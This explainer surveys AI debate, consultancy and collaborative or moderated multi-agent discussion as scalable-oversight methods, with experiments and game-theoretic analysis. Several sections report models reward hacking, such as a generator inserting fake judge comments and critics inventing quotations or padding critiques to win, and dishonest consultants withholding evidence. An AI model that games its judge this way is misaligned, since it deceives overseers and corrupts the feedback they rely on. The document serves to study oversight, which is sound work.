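# Collaborative and Moderated AI Reasoning Compared with Adversarial Debate

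## Ways of using AI to settle a disagreement

Two AI systems can argue opposite sides of a disagreement in front of a judge, who picks the winner. They can also pool their evidence and look for the answer together. Alternatively, an AI system can guide the discussion between the parties without taking a side, or write a statement they can all accept. The parties may be people, AI systems or a mixture. In most of the research, the AI systems are large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots.

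Much of this work grew out of a safety problem called scalable oversight. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the problem of keeping human supervision dependable when AI systems have become more capable than their supervisors. The term also covers the methods meant to solve this problem. Several of these methods rest on the hope that someone who cannot check an answer directly can still follow an argument about it. Other researchers want to get more accurate answers or help groups of people agree.

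### One disagreement, several methods

In an invented example, a city opens a bus lane on its main street and later publishes a report. According to the summary, the average bus trip along the street fell from 14 minutes to 11. An appendix notes that roadworks on the street ended in the week the lane opened. A user asks two language models, A and B, whether the report supports the claim that the lane made buses faster. A answers yes and cites the three-minute drop. B answers no, because the end of the roadworks could explain it.

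The dispute depends on when the city took the 14-minute measurement. If that was before the roadworks began, B's objection fails, but if it was during the roadworks, A's evidence proves little. Researchers call such a claim the crux of a disagreement, because settling it changes someone's answer. The appendix shows that the city took the measurement during the roadworks, so the correct answer is no.

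The cheapest method skips discussion altogether. In **majority voting** the user puts the question to several models, or to one model several times, and takes the most common answer. (A and B alone would tie.)

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed **adversarial debate** as a way to train AI systems. In this method, A must defend yes and B must defend no. The two debaters take turns making statements, and a judge, who may be a person or another model, reads the exchange and picks an answer. Each debater gains only when the judge picks its answer, so A would emphasize the three minutes and B the roadworks. If A finds the date in the appendix, it has an incentive to leave it out, and the method relies on B to bring it up. The judge usually knows less than the debaters, and Jiang and colleagues distinguish two forms of this gap. The judge may not have the document,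 or may have it but be unable to follow the argument.

To test whether a second debater adds anything, researchers compare debate with **consultancy**, in which the judge questions a single expert. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave their consultant one of two answers to defend, with a 50% chance that it was the wrong one. They also doubled the consultant's length limit so that the judge could read as much argument per round as in a debate. They meant the setup as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which a model learns to produce outputs that people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true from false, that training favours outputs that merely sound true.

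In a **consensus-seeking** discussion, A and B read each other's answers and revise their own until they agree or reach the round limit. Either may persuade the other. In a **collaborative** discussion, both agents are meant to supply true and informative evidence, whichever answer it favours. If A finds the date, A should report it, even though it shows that A's own answer is wrong. A judge can still give the verdict at the end.

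Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, express the difference between these three modes as a difference in payoffs. Write $Y$ for the correct answer, $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ for the agents' answers and $Y_J$ for the judge's verdict. Leaving out some of the conditions in their notation, the payoffs are:

- adversarial debate: $P(Y_J = Y_A)$ for A and $P(Y_J = Y_B)$ for B, the chance that the judge sides with each;
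- consensus-seeking discussion: $P(Y_A = Y_B)$ for both, the chance that they agree;
- collaborative discussion: $I(Y; m \mid \text{what is already known})$, the information that a message $m$ adds about the correct answer.

The correct answer $Y$ appears only in the collaborative payoff. The other two modes can favour the truth only indirectly, for instance because true claims are easier to defend. The payoffs are also idealisations, since Chen and colleagues convey them to the agents through prompt instructions, which a model may not follow closely.

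A **moderator**, which many papers call a facilitator, steers a discussion while it runs. It can set the agenda, invite a participant to speak, challenge a claim, summarise or stop the discussion. In the bus case, a good moderator would ask both models when the city took the first measurement and let them answer. Collaborative and consensus-seeking discussions can both have a moderator, so moderation is not an alternative to either.

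A **mediator** collects the participants' views and drafts a statement for them to accept or criticise. The Habermas Machine does this for groups of people. In the disagreement between A and B, a mediator might write that bus trips were three minutes shorter after the lane opened. Both models could accept that statement, but the user would still not know whether the report supports the claim. Mediation makes more sense when the participants want different things.

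### Walton and Krabbe's types of dialogue

Philosophers of argument sorted conversations by purpose well before language models existed. The most commonly used classification comes from Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, who distinguished six types of dialogue in 1995. Each type has a starting situation, an overall goal, and individual aims for the participants. In *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity*, Walton and Macagno (2007) treat the types as normative models of how each kind of conversation ought to go, and note that real conversations often mix them.

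*Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (Aberdein, 2020) reproduces the scheme as a grid of three starting situations by three goals. Three of the nine cells are empty. For example, two parties who face an open problem with no prior commitments have nothing to quarrel about.

Chen and colleagues match competitive protocols to persuasion and their collaborative protocol to inquiry. The other pairings in the table are based on the starting situation and goal, and some are approximate.

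| Type | Starting situation | Goal | Nearest AI protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | Resolve the conflict by argument | Adversarial debate, in part |
| Inquiry | An open problem | Prove or disprove a claim | Collaborative discussion |
| Deliberation | A need for action | Reach a decision | Moderated discussion, or mediation, about what to do |
| Negotiation | Conflicting interests | Make a deal | Mediation between rival interests |
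| Information-seeking | One party lacks knowledge | Spread knowledge | Consultancy |
| Eristic (quarrel) | Antagonism | Reach a provisional accommodation | None by design |

Adversarial debate only partly matches persuasion dialogue, in which each side tries to change the other side's mind. Walton, in *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, counts persuasion as rational only if the argument starts from premises that the other party accepts. A debater in front of a judge does not need to convince its opponent. Walton and Krabbe treated debate as a mix of persuasion and quarrel held before a third party, which fits the AI protocol better. By contrast, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, built a platform on which people and language models hold persuasion dialogues. These can end when one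 side concedes the other's claim or withdraws its own, and neither side has to persuade a judge.

Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024), in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, point out that an agent cannot target its own argument in a formal persuasion dialogue but should be able to in an inquiry, since the aim is to get at the truth. A needs this freedom to report the date in the appendix. According to Walton, the strictest form of inquiry is cumulative, meaning that a statement the participants have accepted stays accepted to the end. Collaborative AI protocols let agents change their answers, so they resemble the looser kind of inquiry that Walton describes for cases with more uncertainty.

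To the judge, consultancy looks like information-seeking dialogue. Walton and Krabbe's typology even allows for a dishonest consultant, since it lists hiding knowledge as well as passing it on among participants' aims in that type. Consensus-seeking discussion is the hardest to place because it usually addresses a question suited to an inquiry but produces a settlement, as a negotiation does. Walton and Macagno describe the parties' commitments in a negotiation as concessions, not as assertions that something is true.

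Conversations also change type as they go, which Walton and Krabbe called a dialectical shift. Some shifts help. People deciding whether to build a nuclear reactor may stop to ask experts whether reactors are safe, then return to the decision better informed. Other shifts do harm, as when a wage negotiation turns into a quarrel. Part of a moderator's job is to start helpful shifts and prevent harmful ones.

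### Correct answers and agreed answers

The user's question about the bus report has a correct answer, but the city council's question of whether to keep the lane may not. A shopkeeper who lost the parking outside her door and a commuter who takes the bus can accept every figure in the report and still disagree, because they weigh parking and travel time differently. The council may at most be able to look for an answer that both find acceptable. Walton makes much the same distinction: inquiry aims at truth, deliberation at a decision about what to do, and negotiation at a settlement both sides can accept.

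Papers on AI and disagreement often conflate reaching agreement with finding the right answer, usually by treating consensus as a sign that a discussion worked. Jiang and colleagues distinguish three possible outcomes of a discussion between two agents, one of which starts with the right answer. Both may end on the right answer (truth-consensus), both may end on the wrong one (the agreement trap), or they may still disagree. An observer who can see only whether the agents agree cannot tell truth-consensus from the agreement trap.

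Agreement is informative when parties reach it independently, and majority voting depends on this. It is much less informative when the agents are trying to agree. Everyone can also agree to a statement because it leaves out the point in dispute, as the mediator's sentence about the three minutes did.

Accuracy also doesn't show that a method can produce acceptable answers. To find that out, someone has to ask the people who will live with them. Measuring accuracy requires an answer key, and nobody has one for the council's question. Even where a key exists, a debate ends when the judge rules, whether or not anyone else accepts the ruling. A protocol could lead judges to the right verdict every time without bringing the shopkeeper and the commuter any closer to agreement.

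Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues discuss a harder case, an imagined conversation about abortion between a person and an AI system. The person ranks the right to life above a woman's right to choose, and the system asks why. They note that there is typically no way to resolve the conflict when people appeal to conflicting rights, so the conversation moves on to evidence about the consequences of each policy. The system is meant to explore the ethical arguments with the person without pressing for a particular judgement. They call such conversations inquiries, which stretches Walton and Krabbe's term because the conversations don't end in proof, though the person may come away with a more considered view of their own.

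Most practical disputes involve both questions of fact and decisions about what to do. A council deciding whether to keep a bus lane, for example, should first find out whether the lane made buses faster, but the method that settles that question may be a poor choice for making the decision.

### What papers mean by "debate"

The machine learning literature uses the word "debate" widely, often for exchanges in which nobody is trying to win. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies of "multi-agent debate" and found no widely accepted definition. One early paper has the agents work towards "a common final answer", another does not require consensus, and a third has them argue "tit for tat" while a judge manages the process. The review's own criteria include agents that "collaboratively discuss to solve the same task".

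Methods of choosing the final answer vary just as much. Of the 151 approaches that Motger and colleagues extracted from those studies, 52.3% left the final answer to the group and 39.1% left it to a judge. An adversarial debate in the 2018 sense always has a judge, so about half of these "debates" don't meet that definition for that reason alone.

The difference shows in the prompts. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) uses a common "debate" prompt that presents the other agents' solutions as "additional advice" and asks for an updated answer, so the agents cooperatively exchange drafts before a majority vote. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) includes cooperative and adversarial versions of the same debate. Even in the adversarial version, agents are told to stress-test every position, "including your own", and to agree once they are genuinely convinced, whereas a debater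 who did this in the 2018 game would lose.

Role names are also unreliable. In one set of prompts in *Should we be going MAD?* (2023), the "moderator" evaluates both sides and gives the final answer, which is a judge's job. Motger and colleagues also found systems in which a single agent leads the discussion, summarises it and decides the outcome. "Multi-agent discussion" is a safer general name for any exchange in which several AI agents see and respond to each other's answers. Whether a discussion is adversarial depends on what the agents are instructed or rewarded to do, and on who gives the final answer.

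## How adversarial debate works and how well it performs

Researchers have tested adversarial debate more thoroughly than the other ways of settling a disagreement, so it is the baseline that collaboration and moderation have to beat.

### The game and its central claim

The game that Irving and colleagues proposed is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains, the other loses. The judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train a model by having copies of it play this game many times. After training, they could skip the debate and use only the model's opening answer.

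The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If this is true, an agent that lies will usually lose to an opponent that exposes the lie, and training should push both agents towards the truth. Irving and colleagues hope that both agents tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium of the game, where neither agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. They don't try to prove the claim, and they say only experiments can show whether it holds in a given setting.

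One of their examples is a debate about where to go on vacation. The first agent says Alaska, and the second says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. This continues until one agent has no reply that could change the judge's mind. The agents follow a single line through a very large tree of possible arguments instead of listing every consideration, such as the beaches or the weather in February. If both play well, the outcome of that line is evidence about the whole tree.

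Irving and colleagues support the idea with a comparison from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need. They replace the human judge with a fast algorithm $H$. On its own, $H$ can settle only easy questions. If an agent may give it one piece of evidence $x$, it can also settle questions in the class NP, whose answers may be hard to find but are quick to check, like a completed sudoku. In a debate about a question $q$, a second agent can respond with an objection $y$, and the first agent wins only if it has a statement that survives every objection:

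$$\exists x\, \forall y\;\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

Each round adds another layer to the formula. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, a debate with perfect play can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Most theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

Counting prime numbers shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose an agent claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. It must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and because the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong. Say it gives four below 8, which is right, and three from 8 to 15, where there are only two. The opponent points to the second half, and the first agent has to split that half. After four splits it has to defend a claim about a single number,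 for instance that 15 is prime, and the judge can check that. For the primes below a billion, the same procedure takes about 30 splits. An agent that gave the right total would be safe, since its opponent would have no false half to point to.

The comparison, which Irving and colleagues call only an analogy, assumes that both agents play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistake on the small question at the end. It also ignores how much computing power the honest agent might need. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) addresses this with protocols in which the agent with the right answer has the higher expected payoff, even if its computing time is limited and whatever strategy its opponent uses.

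The 2018 paper also included a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. Two search programs saw the whole picture. One, the honest player, argued for the correct digit, and the other, the liar, argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. The judge recognized 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, but chose the honest player's digit 88.9% of the time when the six pixels came from a debate. In these debates, the liar had to name its digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time.

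### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Debate's first clear success with natural language used human debaters. Michael and colleagues recruited them, mostly from New York University's debate team, to argue over questions about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. The debaters could show the judge short verbatim quotes. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate's advantage disappeared (78% for debate, 80% for consultancy).

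In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from model debaters by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive one. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Model judges reached 76%, 54% and 48%.

In these experiments the debaters' main advantage over the judge was that they had the story and the judge did not. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks such as mathematics and logic, in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. But it consistently beat letting the judge answer alone only when there was a text hidden from the judge, and even then most judges did better when they could read the text themselves.

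Consultancy is also a weak baseline, because half the time the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues therefore examined consultants that argued for the answer they would have chosen themselves. Judges believed these consultants about equally often whether they were right or wrong. In the matching version of debate, where an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges rejected wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected more right ones.

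*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) compared protocols by how much better an agent scores when it argues for the true answer than for the false one. If a judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after hearing an agent argue for it, and gives the false answer 0.6 after hearing an agent argue for that, the advantage of telling the truth is $\log 0.8 - \log 0.6 \approx 0.29$.

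Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues reported their results using a related score with a maximum of 2. Four versions of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, ahead of all the other protocols. But a judge with no help scored 1.24, so debate added little. Consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37, far worse than no help. The researchers suspect that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. The test was small, with 100 grade-school mathematics questions and one judge model, GPT-4o-mini.

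### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Judges in the hidden-text experiments had almost no opinion before the debate. Irving and colleagues had worried about judges who already hold a false belief that no argument can change. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this case directly in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

The study used 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion and black hole imaging. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns of at most 100 words each. The judges were not experts, and about half of them held a false general belief about the topic, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The judges all chose a statement before the session and again afterwards. The study included 507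 people in five conditions: debate, consultancy, debate followed by a related question, and two kinds of group discussion.

In the basic debate condition, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Consultancy produced no gain (51.3% before, 48.8% after). This is good evidence that debate can correct mistaken people, although the debate group had more room to improve because it started ten points lower. Its final accuracy was less than eight points above the 50% expected from guessing. Judges who were confident after the debate were more often right. In a pool that included judges who later discussed the debate in groups, 61.3% of all judges were right, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

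Carro and colleagues also tested panels of judges who had all seen the same debate. The human panels' votes in the table are calculated from answers that the judges had already given individually, and each model panel consisted of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.

| Judges | How they reached the final answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One judge, after consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
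| People | One judge, after debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Debate, then majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| People | Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| People | Debate, then group discussion | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| People, discussing with two models | Debate, then group discussion | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| Models | Debate, then majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| Models | Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 52.5% | 55.3% |
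| Models | Debate, then discussion without a duty to agree | 51.1% | 50.0% |

Of these, only the single human judges after debate and the two human votes improved significantly. Discussing the debate as a group did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Results for single model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after a debate. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change just short of statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 did no better with consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%. Carro and colleagues point out that the models probably knew many of the facts from their training, which left debate little to add.

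They also instructed model judges to start from a true or a false belief, to imitate the human judges. Debate mostly reinforced the belief assigned to Claude Sonnet 4. Its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it started from a false belief and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it started from a true one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, and its accuracy when starting from a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

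The model panels in the table contained judges with both kinds of belief, so Carro and colleagues could measure which judges changed their answers during discussion. Judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the majority. When the panel had to reach consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%, and the panel's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. This drop came from panels in which most judges had started with the true belief.

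Minority judges who were right gave in more often than those who were wrong, by 25.8% to 17.7% in panels of three and by 16.5% to 8.6% in panels of seven. Yet the ones who were right had reported slightly more confidence. The wrong view may have been more persuasive, or the models may have held on to a false belief more firmly when instructed to have it. In panels of different models, minority judges who were wrong gave in more often. With seven judges, 27.8% of them did, compared with 11.1% of those who were right, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different demographic personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

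### Debate as a training signal

All the experiments above used debate to help a judge answer a question. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it for its original purpose, which was training. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human raters. If the rating model is weak, the model being trained can learn to exploit the rater's mistakes instead of getting better at the task, which is called reward hacking.

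In their setup, a generator solves a mathematics problem and a critic argues that the solution is wrong. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learns both roles. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays fixed and votes eight times on each solution. The generator's reward is its share of the votes, $r$, and the critic's is $1 - r$. The researchers compared this with training the generator alone against the same judge. Neither method had access to the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

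Without a critic, the generator's accuracy peaked early and then fell, while its reward kept rising. It learned to insert fake comments from the judge, and by 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained them. With a critic, the generator did not develop this behaviour, and the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

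A two-point gain in accuracy is modest. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy staying near its peak, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. The researchers also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to under 50 words. Letting the generator answer the critic then helped, though it had made no difference with the normal judge.

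The critic could also hack the judge. In early runs without a word limit, critiques kept getting longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to cap critiques at 50 to 150 words, and they think that players in debate training will hack the judge by default unless the rules restrict them. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution even under a word limit. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training made the generator more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Whether debate reduces reward hacking therefore seems to depend a lot on how the designers balance the game.

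### Debate for labelling answers

Judges can also use debate to label finished answers as right or wrong, and developers can then use the labels as rewards. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract visual puzzles. A proposer wrote a solution, and a critic stated whether it agreed and why. Both then argued for their positions, and a weaker model gave the verdict. For comparison, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

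Judges were scored on macro-F1, which averages how well they identify correct solutions and how well they identify wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points on three of the five pairs of models and made no clear difference on the other two. On the three pairs that improved, judges approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before.

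Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed the later rebuttals, the verdict stayed the same in 94% to 99% of cases on the successful pairs. A single independent critique takes much less computation than a full debate, and it seems to be enough for labelling answers. Elasky and colleagues note that rebuttals might still be useful in training, which they did not test.

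In a forum discussion of these results, a debate researcher questioned whether the protocol was adversarial debate. The researcher argued that if the critic may agree with the proposer, the setup is really a grader with some extra structure, and that what matters for scalable oversight is whether the judge finds the truth when the agents are trying to win. The team accepted that its protocol was collaborative but defended it as a fairer comparison, because making agents argue for answers they think are wrong puts consultancy at an artificial disadvantage. It also said it wanted to train models on both versions. The researcher also suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate, and the team responded that plain accuracy had risen by 7.6 to 10.9 points on the three successful pairs.

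Both the labelling study and the debate game proposed by Irving and colleagues let the agents give the same answer, and Irving and colleagues stressed that neither agent has to lie. But only one agent can win their game, while both can win in the labelling study, where the models only followed prompts and weren't trained on a reward for winning. The 2026 training study suggests that this difference matters. One version of its critic prompt asked for an "Honest Broker" that would confirm correct solutions, and early in training the critic often conceded. By the end it rarely did, and it raised the same petty objections as a critic told to attack, because it was rewarded only when the generator lost. The labelling results are therefore good evidence for having a second model check an answer, but little evidence of what happens when that model is rewarded for persuading the judge.

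### When debate helps

Debate has worked best when the debaters have information that the judge lacks and the judge can verify what they quote. Khan and colleagues expect it to fail without verification, because a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would be unable to tell.

The gap in ability between judge and debaters also matters. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, when there was no hidden text, debate produced a significant gain over answering alone only for GPT-3.5, a mid-strength judge. The weakest judge did worse with debate, and so did a judge that was the same model as the debaters. In the labelling study, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better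 than the judge at this, and the judge did less checking when a critic was present. In one of these pairs, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

These patterns come from model judges and may not hold for people. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' study were probably further behind the debaters than any of the models were, yet they benefited.

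Judges generally do better with more skilful debaters and worse with more skilful consultants. Khan and colleagues found both effects when they selected arguments for persuasiveness, though Kenton and colleagues found only a small benefit from stronger debaters across a wider set of tasks. Michael and colleagues' analysis of mistakes suggests why the two protocols differ. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which a better debater would do less often. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a more skilful one would hide it more effectively.

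Competition alone does not guarantee better accuracy, even under good conditions, and non-expert judges have done better with collaboration than with debate. All of these experiments used questions with a known correct answer. Kenton and colleagues warn in their 2026 study that judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones when a question depends on values.

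## How incentives change what the agents say

Some critics in the 2026 training study invented quotations and raised petty objections, because they earned a reward only when the generator lost. Chen and colleagues explain such behaviour more generally, arguing that an agent rewarded only for winning has no particular reason to tell the judge the truth. They add that rewarding only agreement gives agents a reason to withhold useful objections, so they propose rewarding agents for the information they supply. Their argument builds on a branch of game theory that studies messages with no direct effect on the players' payoffs.

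### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the listener cannot check it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company, Rayco, that has two jobs and a new employee, Sally. One job suits a person of high ability and the other a person of low ability. Sally knows her ability, but Rayco thinks high and low are equally likely.

If Sally prefers the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie, so Rayco can believe her. If the demanding job pays more and she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

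Sally's words may tell Rayco nothing even when she has no reason to lie. If Rayco ignores everything she says, she might as well talk at random, and Rayco is then right to ignore her. Neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour, so economists call this a **babbling equilibrium**. Rayco then always gives Sally the undemanding job, because in Farrell and Rabin's example it gains 3 when the undemanding job is the right choice and only 1 when the demanding job is.

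Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, but that doesn't make babbling likely. Farrell and Rabin call babbling absurd when Sally has no reason to lie. Listeners who share the speaker's language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

When the speaker's and listener's interests differ only a little, some information gets through. Sobel and Crawford (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the speaker then gives a vague report that places the truth within a range. Wolitzky (2024) works through an example in *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course. The speaker knows a number between 0 and 1. The listener wants to guess it exactly, but the speaker wants the guess to be 0.1 too high. The listener would not believe an exact report, because the speaker would always add a little. In the best equilibrium, the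 speaker reveals only whether the number is above or below 0.3. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more precise the report can be.

Wolitzky describes two ways for a listener to get the full truth from a pair of biased speakers, but neither carries over to two debaters who both know the answer and want opposite verdicts. The first is to threaten that, if their reports differ, the listener will do something both speakers would hate. A judge can't make this threat because every verdict is good for one of the debaters. The second is to ask each speaker only about matters on which that speaker's bias gives it nothing to gain. The mathematical result behind this method excludes speakers whose biases are exactly opposed.

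### From payoffs to verdicts

Chen and colleagues consider questions with two possible answers, $Y = 1$ and $Y = 0$. In their main experiments, $Y = 1$ means that a text written by a language model contains an error. The judge first reads the agents' initial explanations ($X_0$) and then the messages $m_A$ and $m_B$.

They describe the judge's belief as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of $Y = 1$ divided by the probability of $Y = 0$. Positive log-odds favour "error" and negative log-odds favour "no error". Each message shifts the belief by its log-likelihood ratio:

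$$\Lambda = \Lambda_0(X_0) + \ell_A + \ell_B, \qquad \ell_i = \log \frac{P(m_i \mid Y = 1, X_0)}{P(m_i \mid Y = 0, X_0)}$$

A message that is equally likely whether or not there is an error has a ratio of 1, so it shifts the belief by $\log 1 = 0$. Adding the shifts assumes that the messages are independent pieces of evidence.

In an invented example, a text contains an error, but the judge starts at $-0.4$, leaning towards "no error". Agent A has noticed a broken requirement, and a truthful message about it is worth $+1.0$, which means the judge would expect such a message about 2.7 times as often when there is an error as when there is none. Agent B thinks the text is fine, but it can truthfully mention an awkward phrase worth $+0.2$.

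| What reaches the judge | Log-odds | Probability of an error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only uninformative messages | $-0.4$ | 40% | No error |
| The $+0.2$ message, without A's dissent | $-0.4 + 0.2 = -0.2$ | 45% | No error |
| Both truthful messages | $-0.4 + 1.0 + 0.2 = +0.8$ | 69% | Error |

In Chen and colleagues' theory, the payoffs determine which row applies. Competing debaters gain only when the judge picks their answer. Whatever rule the judge follows, they can therefore settle into babbling, which means choosing their messages without regard to the truth, and the first row then applies.

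In a consensus-seeking discussion, A has a reason to drop its point about the broken requirement, because the point makes agreement harder. Chen and colleagues model this as a filter that keeps only what both agents accept, and the second row shows the result. In a collaborative discussion, both agents gain by adding information, so the judge hears everything.

To compare the protocols, they use the Bayes risk $R(Z)$, the lowest error rate that any judge could achieve with information $Z$. A judge without a discussion has risk $R(X_0)$. Writing $V$ for the risk under each protocol, their ordering is

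$$V_{\text{collaborative}} \;\le\; V_{\text{consensus}} \;\le\; R(X_0) = V_{\text{competitive}}$$

The equality on the right holds because a judge can always ignore the debate, so the risk need not exceed $R(X_0)$, and the debaters may babble, so no judge can guarantee a lower risk. The inequality on the left holds because filtering a transcript cannot add information about the answer, so an ideal judge does at least as well with the full transcript.

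### What the ordering proves

The three risks do not measure the same thing. A game can have several equilibria, and Chen and colleagues score competitive debate at the one that is worst for the judge and the two other protocols at the one that is best:

$$V_{\text{competitive}} = \min_J \max_e P(\text{error}), \qquad V_{\text{consensus}},\, V_{\text{collaborative}} = \min_J \min_e P(\text{error})$$

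Here $J$ is the judge's rule and $e$ is an equilibrium between the agents. Scoring consensus-seeking discussion by its worst equilibrium would remove its advantage, because two agents that answer "yes" to every question always agree, which earns them the highest possible payoff but gives the judge no information.

Competitive debate can also do much better than its worst equilibrium. Suppose two coins are tossed, each debater sees a different one, and the judge must decide whether they match. One debater wins if the judge says they match, and the other wins if the judge says they differ. If the judge takes both reports at face value, neither debater can gain by lying, because neither knows how the other's coin landed and so can't tell which report would help. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium, in which the judge is always right. Babbling is also an equilibrium, in which the judge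 is right half the time, and $V_{\text{competitive}}$ reflects only the babbling equilibrium.

If both debaters know the whole answer, it no longer matters which equilibrium they play, because each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. If the judge cannot check any message, the debaters have the same options whatever the truth is, so their chances of winning cannot depend on the truth. A debate of this kind can help the judge only if some statements are easier to make when they are true.

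Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model a debate in which a list of features describes the world and debaters take turns revealing the value of one feature. Because the judge can check any single feature, an opponent can expose a lie, so they leave lies out of the analysis. If each debater has at least as many turns as there are features that determine the answer, either debater can reveal everything relevant, and debaters who play optimally give the true answer.

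Adding just one more feature can make the debate end in the worst possible error. Suppose the question is whether ten statements are all true, and they are. The honest debater has to establish all ten, while its opponent only has to avoid helping. Kovařík and Carey also construct questions on which a dishonest debater can stall by revealing a fact that looks damaging, which the honest debater has to spend a turn explaining away. They suggest that any debate is probably not tracking the truth if swapping the order of the speakers changes the result a lot.

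One version of their model adds log-odds as Chen and colleagues do. Each debater presents the strongest evidence for its side, and the judge's error comes from evidence that nobody had time to present. In the example above, a debater defending "error" would offer both the $+1.0$ and the $+0.2$ messages because both help it win. If its opponent had no counterevidence, the judge would reach the same $+0.8$ as in a collaborative discussion.

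Chen and colleagues call their result a worst-case statement and consider it compatible with the experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, which found debate informative. The judges in those experiments could check quotations, so the debaters' messages were not pure cheap talk.

The collaborative payoff has a different weakness. It assumes that agents already aim to inform the judge, which is what a protocol is supposed to achieve. Agents with this aim will unsurprisingly inform the judge when they can. The difficulty is getting a model to have the aim, and nobody can give the reward directly on a question whose answer is unknown. Chen and colleagues only prompt their agents to collaborate, though they suggest that developers could train models on an information reward in future.

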